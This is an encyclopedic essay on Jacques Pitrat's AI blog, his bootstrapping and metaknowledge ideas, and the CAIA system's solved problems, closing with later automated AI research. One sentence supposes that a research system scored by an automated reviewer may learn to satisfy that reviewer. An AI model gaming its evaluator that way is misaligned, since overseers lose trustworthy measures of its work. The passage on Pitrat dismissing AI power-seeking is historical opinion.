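# Jacques Pitrat's blog "Bootstrapping Artificial Intelligence" (2013–2019)

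## Jacques Pitrat, his blog and the idea of bootstrapping

Jacques Pitrat (1934–2019) was a French computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research in France. He trained as an armaments engineer and worked in an army laboratory from 1959 to 1967. In 1966 he defended a thesis on a program that proved theorems with heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search. In 1967 he moved to the CNRS, the French national research centre, where he stayed until he reached the age limit in 2000. In *L'œuvre scientifique de Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)*, Prade and Haton (2022), colleagues who were never his students, call him the first person in France to do research in AI. They also note that his thesis already dealt with "metatheorems", theorems about theorems.

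He taught AI in Paris for three decades and supervised 70 doctoral theses, on subjects from theorem proving to the game of Go and a robot that followed cooking recipes. In 1994 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected him a Fellow, in part "for his many valuable contributions involving metaknowledge". His former student Tristan Cazenave, who wrote the CNRS tribute, remembered that Pitrat had dedicated his book on natural language to the first AI system able to understand it. Baron and Grandbastien recall in *Introduction (EN)* (2022) that in November 2018, when he was 84 and retired, he introduced himself to a colloquium at Sorbonne University as a "full-time researcher in AI". He died in October 2019.

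### The blog

Pitrat wrote his blog in English from 2013 to 2019. Its address was bootstrappingartificialintelligence.fr, but its title was "My view on Artificial Intelligence". The link on the Chessprogramming wiki also includes the tagline "Just another WordPress site", the blogging software's default, which Pitrat evidently never changed. He used the blog for reflections on AI and for the results of his experiments with CAIA, the program he was building to do AI research in his place. He also wrote about his opinion of the singularity, the supposed point at which AI improves itself and surpasses human intelligence.

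Four posts can be identified, three of them by date, but only second-hand, from colleagues who quoted or retold them in a 2022 memorial issue of a French AI journal. Baron and Grandbastien report two of them. In October 2015, Pitrat wrote that he had been doing AI research for 55 years and developing CAIA for 30, and that much work remained. "I don't have another 55 years in which to complete it", he added, and he hoped that others would carry on. On 12 May 2017, he argued that a system like CAIA needs a researcher who can give it at least half of his time for many years, and that a career in public research no longer allows this.

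*Métaconnaissance ou Apprentissage en profondeur ?* (Quinqueton, 2022) is the source for the other two posts. In "CAIA as a mathematician – part 1", from February 2019, Pitrat went through CAIA's solution to a problem in number theory. The fourth post, which is undated, discusses a well-known puzzle in which one mathematician is given the product of two whole numbers, another is given their sum, and each works out the numbers from what the other says they don't know. Pitrat used the puzzle to show how hard it is to state a problem formally, and concluded that doing so takes too much intelligence to be left to humans.

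The ideas in Pitrat's blog were much older than the blog itself. He also had a personal website, and he set out his views at length in a report, *A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist* (2008), and in books, the last of which was *Artificial Beings* (2009). The word "bootstrapping" in the blog's address goes back to work he began around 1980 on how a program should store its knowledge.

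### Declarative knowledge and metaknowledge

Procedural knowledge takes the form of a program that a machine can run and that specifies the order of the steps. Declarative knowledge consists of facts or rules, without instructions for when and how to use them. *Le projet RefPerSys, un successeur potentiel du système Caia de Jacques Pitrat* (Starynkevitch and Chakravarti, 2021) quotes an example that Pitrat gave in 1982, the statement A = B + C. As an instruction in an ordinary programming language, it can only add B and C and store the result in A. If the statement is a declaration, a system can use it to compute A as B + C, B as A − C, or C as A − B, and to find a contradiction if it already has all three values and they disagree.

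Although the equation is flexible, it doesn't specify which use is right at a given moment. Expert systems, the dominant kind of AI program in the 1980s, had this problem on a large scale. They stored their knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules to a set of facts. From the fact that Russell is a logician and the rule "if x is a logician, then x is odd", the engine derives that Russell is odd. With thousands of rules, the engine needs a way to choose the next one, and programmers usually left the knowledge of how to choose implicit in the engine's code.

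Pitrat wanted it out in the open. In 1979, replying to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, he argued that people should be able to hand a program its knowledge in bulk, and add, remove or change items freely. To cope with such a heap, the program would need knowledge about how to use knowledge. That is metaknowledge, and in Pitrat's usage the term also covers knowledge about how to find, choose or explain knowledge. Porcheron (2022), in *Jacques Pitrat, la métaconnaissance et le bootstrap de l'IA*, who wrote his thesis under Pitrat, gives two meta-rules as examples:

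- If rule R1 has fewer premises than rule R2, then R1 is easier to evaluate than R2.
- If rule R1 has fewer conclusions than rule R2, then R1 is less interesting to evaluate than R2.

Premises are the conditions in the "if" part of a rule, and conclusions are what the rule adds when those conditions hold. To use the meta-rules, someone adds facts about the rules to the store, such as how many premises each one has. The same engine that derived Russell's oddness then derives a ranking of the rules.

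The logician rule has one premise. Another of Porcheron's rules says that if y is a friend of x, z is a friend of y, and z is over 20, then z is a friend of x. In his notation this rule has four premises, because looking up the age and comparing it with 20 count separately. The first meta-rule therefore ranks the logician rule as easier. The second doesn't rank them, since each has a single conclusion. The two meta-rules can also conflict. A rule with many premises and many conclusions is rated both harder and more interesting, and further metaknowledge is needed to decide whether to try it. Counting premises is a crude guide to how long a rule takes to check, since one premise that matches a million facts can take longer than four that match a handful. The examples illustrate metaknowledge better than they show how to build a fast system.

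Metaknowledge for discovering new knowledge is much harder to find. Porcheron remembers an example from Pitrat's lectures, which Pitrat took from AM and Eurisko, two discovery programs by the American researcher Douglas Lenat. The rule is that if a concept involves a set, one should look at the cases where the set is very large or very small. Applied to the set of divisors of a whole number, the rule leads to the primes, which have hardly any divisors. The numbers with a great many divisors suggest nothing in particular.

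A rule about rules is still a rule, so a system can apply its metaknowledge to itself. Pitrat used the word "reflexivity" for a system's general ability to examine and change its own knowledge and its own running, and he later connected it with consciousness. In a small example from Porcheron's thesis, a meta-rule searches for a rule whose conclusion adds the kind of facts that another rule has among its premises, and records that the first rule influences the second. The meta-rule applies when the friendship rule is compared with itself, because each new friendship may supply a premise for the next. The system can therefore establish, before it runs the friendship rule, that the engine risks looping.

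### Replacing the program with rules

An inference engine is a program too, with its own instructions for choosing and applying rules. Pitrat's aim was to take those instructions out, a few at a time, and restate them as declarative rules. Quinqueton heard him explain this at Montpellier in 1986. Pitrat suggested, half in play to judge by Quinqueton's telling, that one could measure progress in such "deprogramming" by a half-life, as physicists do for radioactive isotopes: the time it takes to halve the number of instructions in the program. If the engine starts with N₀ instructions and the half-life is h, then after a time t it has

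N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/h)

instructions left. An engine of 10,000 instructions with a half-life of one year would be down to about ten after a decade.

Quinqueton reports no measured half-life for any of Pitrat's systems. *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat* (Sabah, 2022) describes declarative knowledge as easy to inspect and modify but passive, so a system must translate it into active, procedural form before a computer can run it. This translation produces instructions again, possibly more than before; CAIA grew to around half a million lines of C. The half-life measures only the instructions that a person had to write. Pitrat wanted the translator in declarative form too, as metaknowledge for turning rules into programs, but then the translator's own rules need a translator.

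### Bootstrapping

Programmers already had a way round this kind of circle. A compiler is a program that translates from a language people write in, call it L, into the code M that a machine runs. Suppose someone wants to write the compiler for L in L. The machine cannot run it until something has translated it, and the only program for that job is the compiler itself. Bootstrapping, which gets its name from Baron Munchausen's feat of lifting himself by the straps of his own boots, breaks the problem into stages. Porcheron sets them out like this:

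1. Write a compiler C0 directly in M, for a small part of the language, L0. It might have one kind of loop and lack another.
2. Extend L0 to a larger language L1, and write a compiler for L1, called C1, using only L0.
3. Run C0 on C1. The result, C2, is a compiler for L1 that the machine can run.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger and larger languages, until there is a compiler for the whole of L, written in L.

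Only C0 has to be written in machine code, and it can be crude because better compilers soon replace it. Pitrat's own definition, in a 1995 article that Porcheron quotes, resolves the paradox of using something before it exists. He describes a succession of things over time, each better than the last and each helping to make the next. His example was that people used the hammers they had to make better ones.

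Pitrat found that the method also works for rules. The counterpart of C0 is a "starting engine", which accepts only a restricted rule language with few kinds of premise and executes the rules in the order their author listed them. That order is procedural knowledge supplied by hand. This engine can run a first set of meta-rules, which analyse other rules and compile them into efficient programs. With these meta-rules, a second engine can accept a richer language and work out the most efficient order of execution itself. The author can then restate the meta-rules in the richer language, leave out the ordering, and give them to the new engine. In a 1996 paper on his system MACISTE, which Prade and Haton quote, Pitrat described the purpose as supplying metaknowledge "in a more and more declarative form".

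Porcheron tested the idea in his 1990 thesis. He wrote 500 meta-rules, 100 to generate the initial language and 400 to analyse and compile the final one. The meta-rules built a graph of which rules influence which, split it into connected parts, put the parts in order, and chose a suitable execution method. On the rules of an industrial expert system, the compiled version ran much faster than a conventional inference engine. Porcheron took the result to Pitrat, who told him that it was very good and that he now had to apply the meta-rules to themselves.

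He did so for the forty or so meta-rules that compile the conditions of other rules. After compiling themselves, they again ran far faster than on the conventional engine. They also ran slightly faster than the earlier version on the starting engine, where Porcheron had fixed the order by hand, though he gives no timings in his 2022 account. Matching the hand-made order was the main test, because declarative programs are usually criticized as flexible but slow. The experiment covered one round on under a tenth of the meta-rules. The system became more efficient but did not discover any new metaknowledge.

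The comparison with compilers also becomes less apt here. Someone who bootstraps a compiler has a definition of L from the beginning and can check every stage against it, but nobody has such a definition for an artificial AI researcher. A person also has to supply each extension. In *Artificial Beings*, Pitrat called this person the leader of the bootstrap, who studies the results of one version and designs the next. He hoped that the human share of the work would shrink as the versions improved. According to Porcheron, he always stressed how hard it was to find the minimal stock of metaknowledge about learning from which the process could take off.

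### MACISTE, MALICE and CAIA

Pitrat put these ideas into three systems. MACISTE, which he began in 1982, was the first in which he applied metaknowledge to the use of knowledge. MALICE is a general solver for problems stated as constraints, which are conditions that the unknowns must satisfy. It descends from ALICE, a program that his student Jean-Louis Laurière built in the 1970s. CAIA (*Chercheur Artificiel en Intelligence Artificielle*) was meant to be the artificial AI researcher, and MALICE is one of its five agents.

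The boundaries between MALICE, MACISTE and CAIA are unclear. Pitrat traced CAIA back to 1985, yet he was still publishing on MACISTE in 1996. Basile Starynkevitch, to whom Pitrat entrusted CAIA's code in 2016, puts MALICE first and MACISTE second. In his article with Chakravarti, he suggests that all three shared code and data files, and that the name changed as the ambition became more general. If so, they are better thought of as one program that Pitrat kept rebuilding for more than thirty years. By Pitrat's own count, CAIA had gone through about 1,500 versions by 2009, each of which had helped to generate the next.

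## Why Pitrat thought people need AI to build AI

Pitrat gave a compact statement of his reasons in April 2018, in *N'oublions pas l'IA forte !* ("Let's not forget strong AI!"), an article in AFIA's *Bulletin No 100* (2018), the newsletter of the French AI association. Strong AI is AI with general intelligence at or above the human level, whereas weak AI handles particular tasks. Pitrat called AI both the easiest science and the hardest. He thought a level of intelligence like ours was not very difficult to reach, except that people have only their own limited intelligence to reach it with. Together with the premises that Sabah attributes to him, the argument goes like this:

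1. AI is the hardest problem people have attempted, and they may not be intelligent enough to solve it.
2. People can hold only about seven items in working memory, cannot observe most of their own reasoning, and cannot add or replace parts of their brains.
3. A program can escape all of these limits.
4. Nothing else intelligent is available to help.
5. So AI systems should do most of the work of building AI.

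Pitrat thought that evolution had fitted people for hunting rabbits, but not particularly for chess, mathematics or AI. He also thought that people cannot observe some of their own reasoning, and gave an example from his schooling. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, a teacher takes any whole number n and forms n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors are all larger than n. A pupil can check every step and still have no idea why anyone would think of n! + 1. Pitrat complained that nobody had explained this to him, and added that even the person who finds a solution doesn't always know how they found it.

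In his 1979 reply to Dreyfus, which Porcheron quotes, Pitrat pointed out that particular problems trigger our knowledge, and that we cannot list it on request. This matters to anyone who builds AI by writing down what experts know.

A program can stop in the middle of a task, record its complete state, and resume where it left off, whereas a person who stops to write down a good idea often loses their train of thought. A program can also run slightly different copies of itself to learn which parts matter, and take risks because it has a backup. It can replace any of its modules, including the one that replaces modules. Pitrat conceded that people find it hard to use these abilities well in a design, because they have never had them.

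According to Sabah, who doesn't say where the remark comes from, Pitrat also complained that AI researchers are too intelligent and not lazy enough. They solve the difficult part themselves and program the answer, so the system never has to do the work that requires intelligence.

Pitrat credited the idea of AI building AI to a 1960 paper by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon. Their General Problem Solver compared the current state of a problem with the goal, then used a table to look up which rules reduce each kind of difference. A person had to write a new table for every family of problems. The paper proposed that the solver find the table itself, using a second table of differences between tables. The three never got this working on a computer and only simulated it by hand. Pitrat thought it was hard because, unlike in a logic problem, one can find a good table without ever being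 sure that it is the best. He had the same trouble with CAIA when it had to find a method for choosing which intermediate results to keep.

### The sum-and-product puzzle

Researchers usually keep the job of stating the problem for themselves. Pitrat used the blog's puzzle about a product and a sum to show how badly people do it. In Quinqueton's retelling, Alexandre receives the product of two whole numbers from 2 to 100, and Claire receives their sum. Alexandre says he can't find the numbers. Claire replies that she knew he couldn't. Alexandre says that in that case he has found them, and Claire says she has too.

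There are only two unknowns, x and y, but the constraints concern what two people can work out. A solver needs them in a form like this:

- The product xy has more than one pair of factors from 2 to 100. Call such a product ambiguous.
- Every way of splitting the sum x + y into two allowed numbers gives an ambiguous product. Call such a sum safe.
- Exactly one pair of factors of xy has a safe sum. Call such a product decisive.
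- Exactly one way of splitting x + y gives a decisive product.

Claire's first remark eliminates most possibilities. Her sum cannot be the sum of two primes, because if the numbers were both prime, their product would have only one pair of factors and Alexandre would have known the answer. The upper limit rules out every sum above 54. If the sum were 65, for example, the numbers could be 12 and 53, and their product, 636, has no other pair of factors within the limit. Ten sums remain: 11, 17, 23, 27, 29, 35, 37, 41, 47 and 53. For a sum of 17, the possibilities are:

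| Numbers | Product | Safe sums the product allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 15 | 30 | 11, 17 |
| 3, 14 | 42 | 17, 23 |
| 4, 13 | 52 | 17 |
| 5, 12 | 60 | 17, 23 |
| 6, 11 | 66 | 17, 35 |
| 7, 10 | 70 | 17, 37 |
| 8, 9 | 72 | 17, 27 |

Only 52 is decisive. Each of the other nine safe sums has at least two decisive products, so Claire could not have finished with any of them. The numbers are 4 and 13.

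Pitrat noticed a hidden assumption here, that Alexandre and Claire both know about the limit of 100. If neither does, and each knows that the other doesn't, there is a second solution in which both numbers are still below 100. Quinqueton doesn't give it, but 4 and 61 work. Their sum, 65, becomes safe because without the limit 636 can also be 6 × 106, and 4 × 61 is the only decisive product among the splits of 65. The pairs 16 and 73, and 64 and 73, also work, so there are at least three extra solutions rather than one.

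The puzzle partly supports Pitrat's conclusion that people should leave the stating of problems to machines. A person can easily write constraints that look complete but rest on an unstated assumption about who knows what. But the puzzle's wording leaves this open, so a machine reading it would have to make an assumption too. A machine could do better by formalising both readings, solving them, and reporting that the answers differ.

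### Careers, reviewers and a hundred years

In his post of 12 May 2017, Pitrat demanded that a researcher spend half their time on a system like CAIA. Sabah explains that whoever builds a very large system has to master what it contains. Because human memory is limited, this takes a lot of time. University researchers, overloaded with teaching and administration, can rarely find that much. They also have to publish, and much of the work on such a system is thankless and not worth a paper. Pitrat was better placed than most because he had a CNRS research post and then almost two decades of retirement.

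Baron and Grandbastien trace Pitrat's objection to peer review to his 1990 book on metaknowledge, where he criticised conferences for using a "conjunctive" rule, under which every reviewer must approve a paper. He preferred a "disjunctive" rule, under which one convinced reviewer is enough. Suppose three reviewers judge independently and each has a one-in-three chance of liking an unusual paper. The conjunctive rule accepts it 4% of the time and the disjunctive rule 70%. For a safe paper that each reviewer has an 80% chance of liking, the figures are 51% and 99%. Pitrat's rule helps original work, but it also accepts nearly everything else, so a conference with limited space would need another way to choose.

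By 2018 Pitrat had a more fundamental objection, that one can really judge a bootstrap only when it is finished. The quality of a system's results may stay the same for years while people supply a shrinking share of its knowledge, so reviewers who look at performance find no progress. They cannot read the system either, since CAIA had 14,000 rules, many of which it had generated itself. Pitrat also wrote that a bootstrap "detests perfection", because nobody should polish a module whose only purpose is to produce its replacement.

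Waiting decades for results is a lot to ask of whoever funds the work. Pitrat called AI an experimental science, in which researchers find the difficulties by running programs rather than by thinking at a desk. An experiment is weak if nobody else can assess its outcome for decades. To assess progress sooner, one could apply Pitrat's own measure and count how many modules a person wrote and how many the system wrote, then test each replacement against the original on the same problems.

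His team had a partial substitute for outside review in its annual three-day meetings on the island of Berder, which the electricity company EDF supported. Dormoy (2022), in *La collaboration d'EDF avec l'équipe Pitrat, des années 1980 à 2000*, recalls that Pitrat reported there on a year's work towards general AI, and was open about his doubts and his complaints that the task was extremely difficult. Dormoy thinks that the slow pace largely protected the team from the race to publish, and that research funders have very little money for big questions, though they have plenty for small ones.

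In the AFIA article, Pitrat looked a hundred years ahead because he did not expect strong AI to take off within ten. He was cautious about details, recalling that in 1958 everyone he met thought of computers as useful for differential equations and payrolls, and nobody imagined what came later. He said it was not obvious that people would ever reach the singularity. He wanted them to try anyway, since the intermediate systems would be useful, but he doubted that the work would get enough support, because the foreseeable successes of weak AI would give researchers little reason to change direction.

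Pitrat was not worried about AI systems seizing power. He argued that evolution had favoured domineering and aggressive creatures, and that nobody had a reason to build that behaviour into a machine. His argument is more reassuring for a system made of readable rules, which its builders can search for such behaviour, than for one that acquires its behaviour in training.

### Can people build the starting system?

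Pitrat argued that people who are not intelligent enough to build AI could still build the system that builds it, because the starting system would be much simpler than the final one, as a crude first compiler is simpler than a good one. He pointed out that people already work this way, since nobody could design today's computers without computers. He also thought that a half-built system makes its builder more capable. Once its weaknesses are visible, the builder quickly has ideas for removing them and can test them by experiment to find the good ones.

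This removes the contradiction, but someone still has to find the starting metaknowledge, which Pitrat always stressed was difficult. In 2018 he wrote that he had "learned the hard way" that rules which create rules which create rules are not easy to write. The limits of human intelligence that were supposed to make bootstrapping necessary may also be enough to stop it. Pitrat admitted that a bootstrap requires a great deal of human intelligence along the way, and for this reason he doubted that it would ever reach its goal.

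Suppose that people do find this starting metaknowledge. In a 1995 article Pitrat expected progress to be slow at first and then to speed up, because every advance would make the next ones easier. The AI researcher Toby Walsh disputes this kind of reasoning in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), which Porcheron cites. One of Walsh's objections is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Another is diminishing returns. If the first round of self-improvement brings a gain g, and each later round brings r times the gain of the round before, the total after many rounds approaches

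g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r)

whenever r is below 1. With r = ½, endless self-improvement yields only twice the gain of the first round. Only if r is 1 or more does the total grow without limit.

Pitrat's acceleration requires r to be above 1, and the comparison with compilers gives no reason to expect that. A compiler that compiles itself may become faster once, but a second pass over the same source normally produces the same program. Someone has to add a new idea for further gains. Walsh's objection doesn't prove that r is below 1 for AI research either. The value of r has to be found by experiment, and it may change as a system improves.

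### The route through learned networks

Meanwhile, a different kind of AI, the neural network, was making progress. A neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts, and nobody writes its knowledge down as rules. Pitrat's 2018 article does not mention deep learning, the modern form of this approach, or AlphaGo, the Go program that had made it famous. His colleagues had to work out for themselves how his ideas related to deep learning.

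Porcheron regards neural AI as another field of application for them. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 became the best Go player in the world after starting with only the rules and playing against itself. The method works in a loop:

1. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search program uses these suggestions to look ahead, and finds better moves than the network could alone.
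3. Training adjusts the network to match the results of the search.
4. The improved network guides the next search.

Each version of AlphaGo Zero helps to make the next, as in Pitrat's definition of bootstrapping, and the program trains without human games. In 2018 Pitrat wrote that the ultimate aim was to remove all knowledge of human origin from a system, and AlphaGo Zero came close to that for Go. But the loop improves only the program's knowledge of Go. The method of learning, which Pitrat would call metaknowledge, stays as its designers wrote it. Porcheron seems to recognise this limitation, since he proposes research on hybrids of neural and rule-based AI aimed specifically at bootstrapping.

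Quinqueton is less welcoming of deep learning. He grants that it has achieved interesting things, such as driving vehicles and recognising faces, but he thinks it still has the trouble it had in the 1980s with making its learned knowledge explicit. He describes the field's turn away from explicit knowledge as a temporary effect of society's demand for immediate results. He is right that the learned knowledge is still hard to make explicit, but his explanation of deep learning's success looks weaker after five more years, in which the approach has spread to AI research itself.

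Two other colleagues side more with Porcheron. Dormoy (2020), in slides for *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat*, uses machine learning at Go as evidence for Pitrat's premise, because it shows people's limits at solving problems and, even more clearly, their limits at programming. Cazenave (2023), in *Bootstrapping Artificial Intelligence*, a talk whose title echoes the blog's address, quotes Pitrat's prediction of "an artificial AI researcher which will advance AI much better than ourselves". For his thesis under Pitrat in the 1990s, Cazenave had written Introspect, a program that learned Go from no prior knowledge by observing itself and generated hundreds of thousands of lines of C++. His later examples mostly combine search with learning, including systems that found faster methods for sorting and for multiplying matrices. He concludes that AI can improve AI. The examples support this for components,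 but in each of them people had chosen what to improve and how to score it.

By 2026 AI systems were doing much broader parts of the work. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reported in May that engineers and researchers were delegating larger, more complex and more important pieces of their work to AI as the systems improved. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), the company Recursive reported that its automated research system had written 235 kernels, the small programs that carry out the heavy calculations on graphics chips. The kernels averaged 0.754 on a scale where 0.5 is well-optimised standard code and 1.0 is the limit of the hardware, compared with 0.699 for the best previous entries. The search took a couple of days.

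The "AI Scientist", a system that does its own research and writes papers, comes closer to Pitrat's description of an artificial researcher. UBC's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) reports that the papers get better when the system uses a stronger underlying model or more computing power. The team measured the papers' quality with an automated reviewer that predicts whether a conference would accept them. Pitrat might have disliked this measure, since a system that learns to satisfy such a reviewer may learn to avoid the unusual work he wanted to protect.

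None of this is yet AI that develops by itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and wrote that AI systems had not yet been able to improve themselves recursively. Even so, 20 of the 25 researchers counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Some people would rather not aim for full automation. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues for training models specifically to do research with people, on the grounds that AI research involves much more than coding.

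Pitrat was right that AI would take over a growing part of the work of building AI, and that programs would benefit from being easy to copy. His hundred-year horizon now looks far too long for AI's growing role. He was wrong about how AI would come to take on this work, or at least about whether it required his approach. The language models behind today's research agents started from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of knowledge he wanted to eliminate, and they cannot read their own weights as CAIA could read its rules. His argument shows at most that people need help from programs. To show that those programs must hold their knowledge in declarative form, he needed results from CAIA.

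## What CAIA did and what it shows

CAIA worked on problems stated as constraints. Pitrat's examples of such problems in *Artificial Beings* range from crosswords and sudoku to choosing a dinner that suits the guests, the budget and the contents of the fridge. He wrote each problem in a formal language close to mathematical notation, so CAIA never had to interpret ordinary sentences.

Lucas (2022), in *La prise en compte des symétries dans CAIA*, works through one of Pitrat's examples, a magic cube. The cube has 3 × 3 × 3 cells, and the numbers from 1 to 27 must go into them, one each, so that every flat slice of nine cells has the same sum. There are 15 such slices, nine parallel to the faces and six diagonal. The statement for CAIA asks for a value VAL and a one-to-one assignment F of numbers to cells, followed by 15 equations such as

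F(1) + F(2) + … + F(9) = VAL

Nothing in the statement specifies how to search. That is the job of five agents:

- MALICE solves the problem.
- MONITOR watches MALICE, checks whether it is going round in circles, and chooses which unknown to fix next.
- MANAGER allocates resources, proposes experiments and generates new problems.
- ADVISOR checks whether MANAGER is working on interesting tasks.
- ZEUS runs on an interrupt, checks the other four, and restarts MANAGER if necessary.

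### Symmetries and the three ways of solving

Rotating a solved magic cube gives another solution, so a solver that ignores this repeats the same work many times. Before MALICE starts on the cube, MANAGER therefore looks for symmetries, which are rearrangements of the unknowns that leave the set of constraints unchanged. To find them all, it gives MALICE a second constraint problem, which MALICE solves with the same knowledge it uses on any other problem. In his AFIA article, Pitrat used this search as an example of a problem about problems that needs no further level above it.

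MALICE correctly finds 47 symmetries, since a cube has 48 rotations and reflections, including the one that moves nothing. MANAGER then adds inequalities such as F(1) < F(9) to keep only one version of each solution. It uses 14, but nine would be enough: seven to give cell 1 the smallest number of the eight corners, and two to put its three neighbours in order. MANAGER also misses a symmetry. Replacing every number V by 28 − V gives another solution, but MANAGER only looks for rearrangements of the cells, not changes to their numbers.

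MALICE itself can work in three ways, which Quinqueton lists:

1. It reasons from the constraints and makes very few guesses, so the tree of cases stays small, as in a human solution.
2. It writes a brute-force program for the problem, compiles it and runs it.
3. It reasons until only guessing is left, then writes a brute-force program for the reduced problem.

The third way comes from Laurière. His program Rabbit, the successor to ALICE, kept deducing as long as each choice eliminated enough values, then generated a search program for whatever remained. Rabbit gave every constraint a weight, highest for an equation and lowest for "not equal", and divided that weight by the number of unknowns in the constraint. The search started with the unknown that occurred most in heavy constraints, because these are the hardest to satisfy and a wrong value therefore fails early.

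### Half a million lines of C

CAIA translated its own rules into C. Sabah puts the result at 450,000 lines, none of which Pitrat wrote by hand, but this figure most likely describes CAIA as it was around 2010. Sabah (2020), in *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s)*, slides for a memorial seminar, pairs it with 10,000 rules, whereas Pitrat counted 14,000 in April 2018. In his 2022 article, Sabah adds that the programs had been growing for 25 years, which gives about 2010 if counted from a start in 1985. The published code fits this date, since Starynkevitch (2020), in *From CAIA to RefPerSys*, found 506,160 lines of C in a copy whose folder name carries the date 24 February 2016.

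Who wrote the rules is a better measure of what CAIA did for itself than the number of lines, since any compiler produces large amounts of code that nobody wrote, and 450,000 lines from 10,000 rules is 45 lines per rule. Yseop's *Seminar with Jacques Pitrat the father of symbolic AI*, an undated post on a software company's blog by someone who had attended, reports that CAIA had programmed about 15% of its modules. This is the only percentage available, and by that figure a person had programmed most of the modules. It is compatible with Pitrat's remark that CAIA had generated many of its rules, since some modules may contain far more rules than others.

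Pitrat also wrote that when he managed to replace one of his modules with one that CAIA had created, the new module often got better results. This is the most direct evidence he offered for the bootstrap. The article does not list the modules, their scores before and after replacement, or the replacements that failed, and the evidence would be much stronger if it did.

CAIA also depended on other people's programs. Pitrat acknowledged two, the Linux operating system and the C compiler GCC. But he told Starynkevitch that he didn't depend much on GCC because CAIA used only a small part of C. Starynkevitch tested this and found that compiling CAIA used about 80% of GCC's optimisation passes, the stages that make the compiled program faster. He guessed that CAIA would run perhaps 30% slower without them.

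### The Saint-Exupéry problem

The post "CAIA as a mathematician – part 1" followed one of CAIA's solutions in detail. The problem comes from the writer and aviator Antoine de Saint-Exupéry. According to Plane, in *Calcule-moi un parallélépipède…*, he used to set it to his friends as a story about a pharaoh who orders a monument built from cubes of stone. The monument is a rectangular block as tall as the diagonal of its base, and the area of the base is 311,850 times an unknown prime. The task is to find the height. As constraints, with A, B and C positive whole numbers and P prime, this is

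A × B = 311,850 × P

A² + B² = C²

Brute force alone cannot settle this, because nothing limits the size of P. CAIA first finds that swapping A and B changes nothing, so it adds the constraint B ≤ A. It then splits the problem by whether A and B are even or odd. They can't both be odd, because 311,850 is even, so three cases remain.

If A and B are both even, A × B is a multiple of 4. Since 311,850 is not, P must be even, and the only even prime is 2. If just one of them is even, C is odd. The square of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, so the square of the even side, which is the difference between two odd squares, is a multiple of 8. That side must therefore be a multiple of 4, so A × B is again a multiple of 4 and P = 2.

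So A × B = 623,700 in every case. CAIA goes through the pairs of factors and checks whether A² + B² is a perfect square:

| Case | Pairs tried | Solutions (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A even, B even | 30 | none |
| A even, B odd | 36 | none |
| A odd, B even | 24 | (825, 756, 1119) and (1155, 540, 1275) |

Both solutions are correct, so the monument has two possible heights. The number of pairs is also right, since 623,700 = 2² × 3⁴ × 5² × 7 × 11 has 180 divisors, and so 90 pairs of factors, and 30 + 36 + 24 = 90. CAIA therefore tried every pair, and the three cases saved no work once they had established P = 2.

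CAIA also missed a shortcut. The fact about odd squares that it used in the other two cases would have eliminated all 30 pairs at once. If A = 2a and B = 2b, then ab = 155,925, which is odd, so a and b are both odd. Then a² + b² leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8, which no square does.

Pitrat compared this with a human proof from the puzzle site Diophante, which is shorter. The human proof writes (C − A)/B as a fraction M/N in lowest terms and derives

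A = D(N² − M²), B = 2DMN, C = D(M² + N²)

for some whole number D. Multiplying A by B gives 2MN(N − M)(N + M)D² = 311,850 × P. One of M and N is even, so the left side is a multiple of 4 and P = 2, as before. This leaves

MN(N − M)(N + M)D² = 311,850 = 2 × 3⁴ × 5² × 7 × 11

D² has to divide 311,850, so D has to divide 3² × 5 = 45. Quinqueton says the rest follows directly, without backtracking, from the four divisors of 45, which he lists as 3, 5, 9 and 15, but he leaves out 1 and 45. Only two of the six divisors work. D = 3 gives the first solution (M = 7, N = 18), and D = 15 gives the second (M = 2, N = 9). Ruling out the other four takes some trial and error, so the human proof isn't quite as direct as it looks.

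The proof also has a gap, at least in Quinqueton's version. He infers that one of M and N is even because they have no common factor, but two odd numbers can also have no common factor. If someone labels the first solution A = 756 and B = 825, the fraction is 363/825 = 11/25, and 11 and 25 are both odd. The proof needs an extra sentence about which side to call B.

Pitrat claimed that CAIA's solution was the clearer of the two. He had a point, since it needs little more than odd and even numbers, whereas the other introduces M, N and D for no apparent reason, like the n! + 1 that had annoyed him at school. But few people would want to check 90 sums by hand, and the formulas for A, B and C are useful for any problem about right-angled triangles with whole-number sides.

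Quinqueton gives an older example with the opposite result. To show that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides, the school proof draws the height and compares the two halves. The machine proof compares the triangle with its own mirror image, which takes fewer steps but is harder for people to see. It comes from Herbert Gelernter's early geometry program, although Quinqueton recalls it as coming from the General Problem Solver. Two examples can't establish which kind of proof is clearer in general, but in both, only the human proof added something to the figure or the equations.

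### Searching over methods

Sabah illustrates another of CAIA's techniques with the problem of finding all positive whole numbers m and n below 10¹⁸ such that

4m + 3n² = 817,401,078,957,542,034

A program that tries every permitted n has about 10¹⁸ values to test. But 3n² can't exceed the total, so n can't exceed about 522 million, which makes brute force feasible. CAIA doesn't need to try any values. The total and 4m are both even, so 3n² is even, and so is n. Then n² is a multiple of 4, and so is the left side of the equation. But the total on the right ends in 34, so it is not a multiple of 4, and there is no solution. The same argument covers all whole numbers, including negative ones, whereas a search through them would never end.

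CAIA searches over methods instead of values. Each method has triggers that mark when it may be relevant, conditions that rule it out, and priorities that determine how urgent it is. CAIA tries combinations of methods until one of them makes progress. To justify the result, it only has to list the methods that led to it, whereas a brute-force search has to account for every value it rejected.

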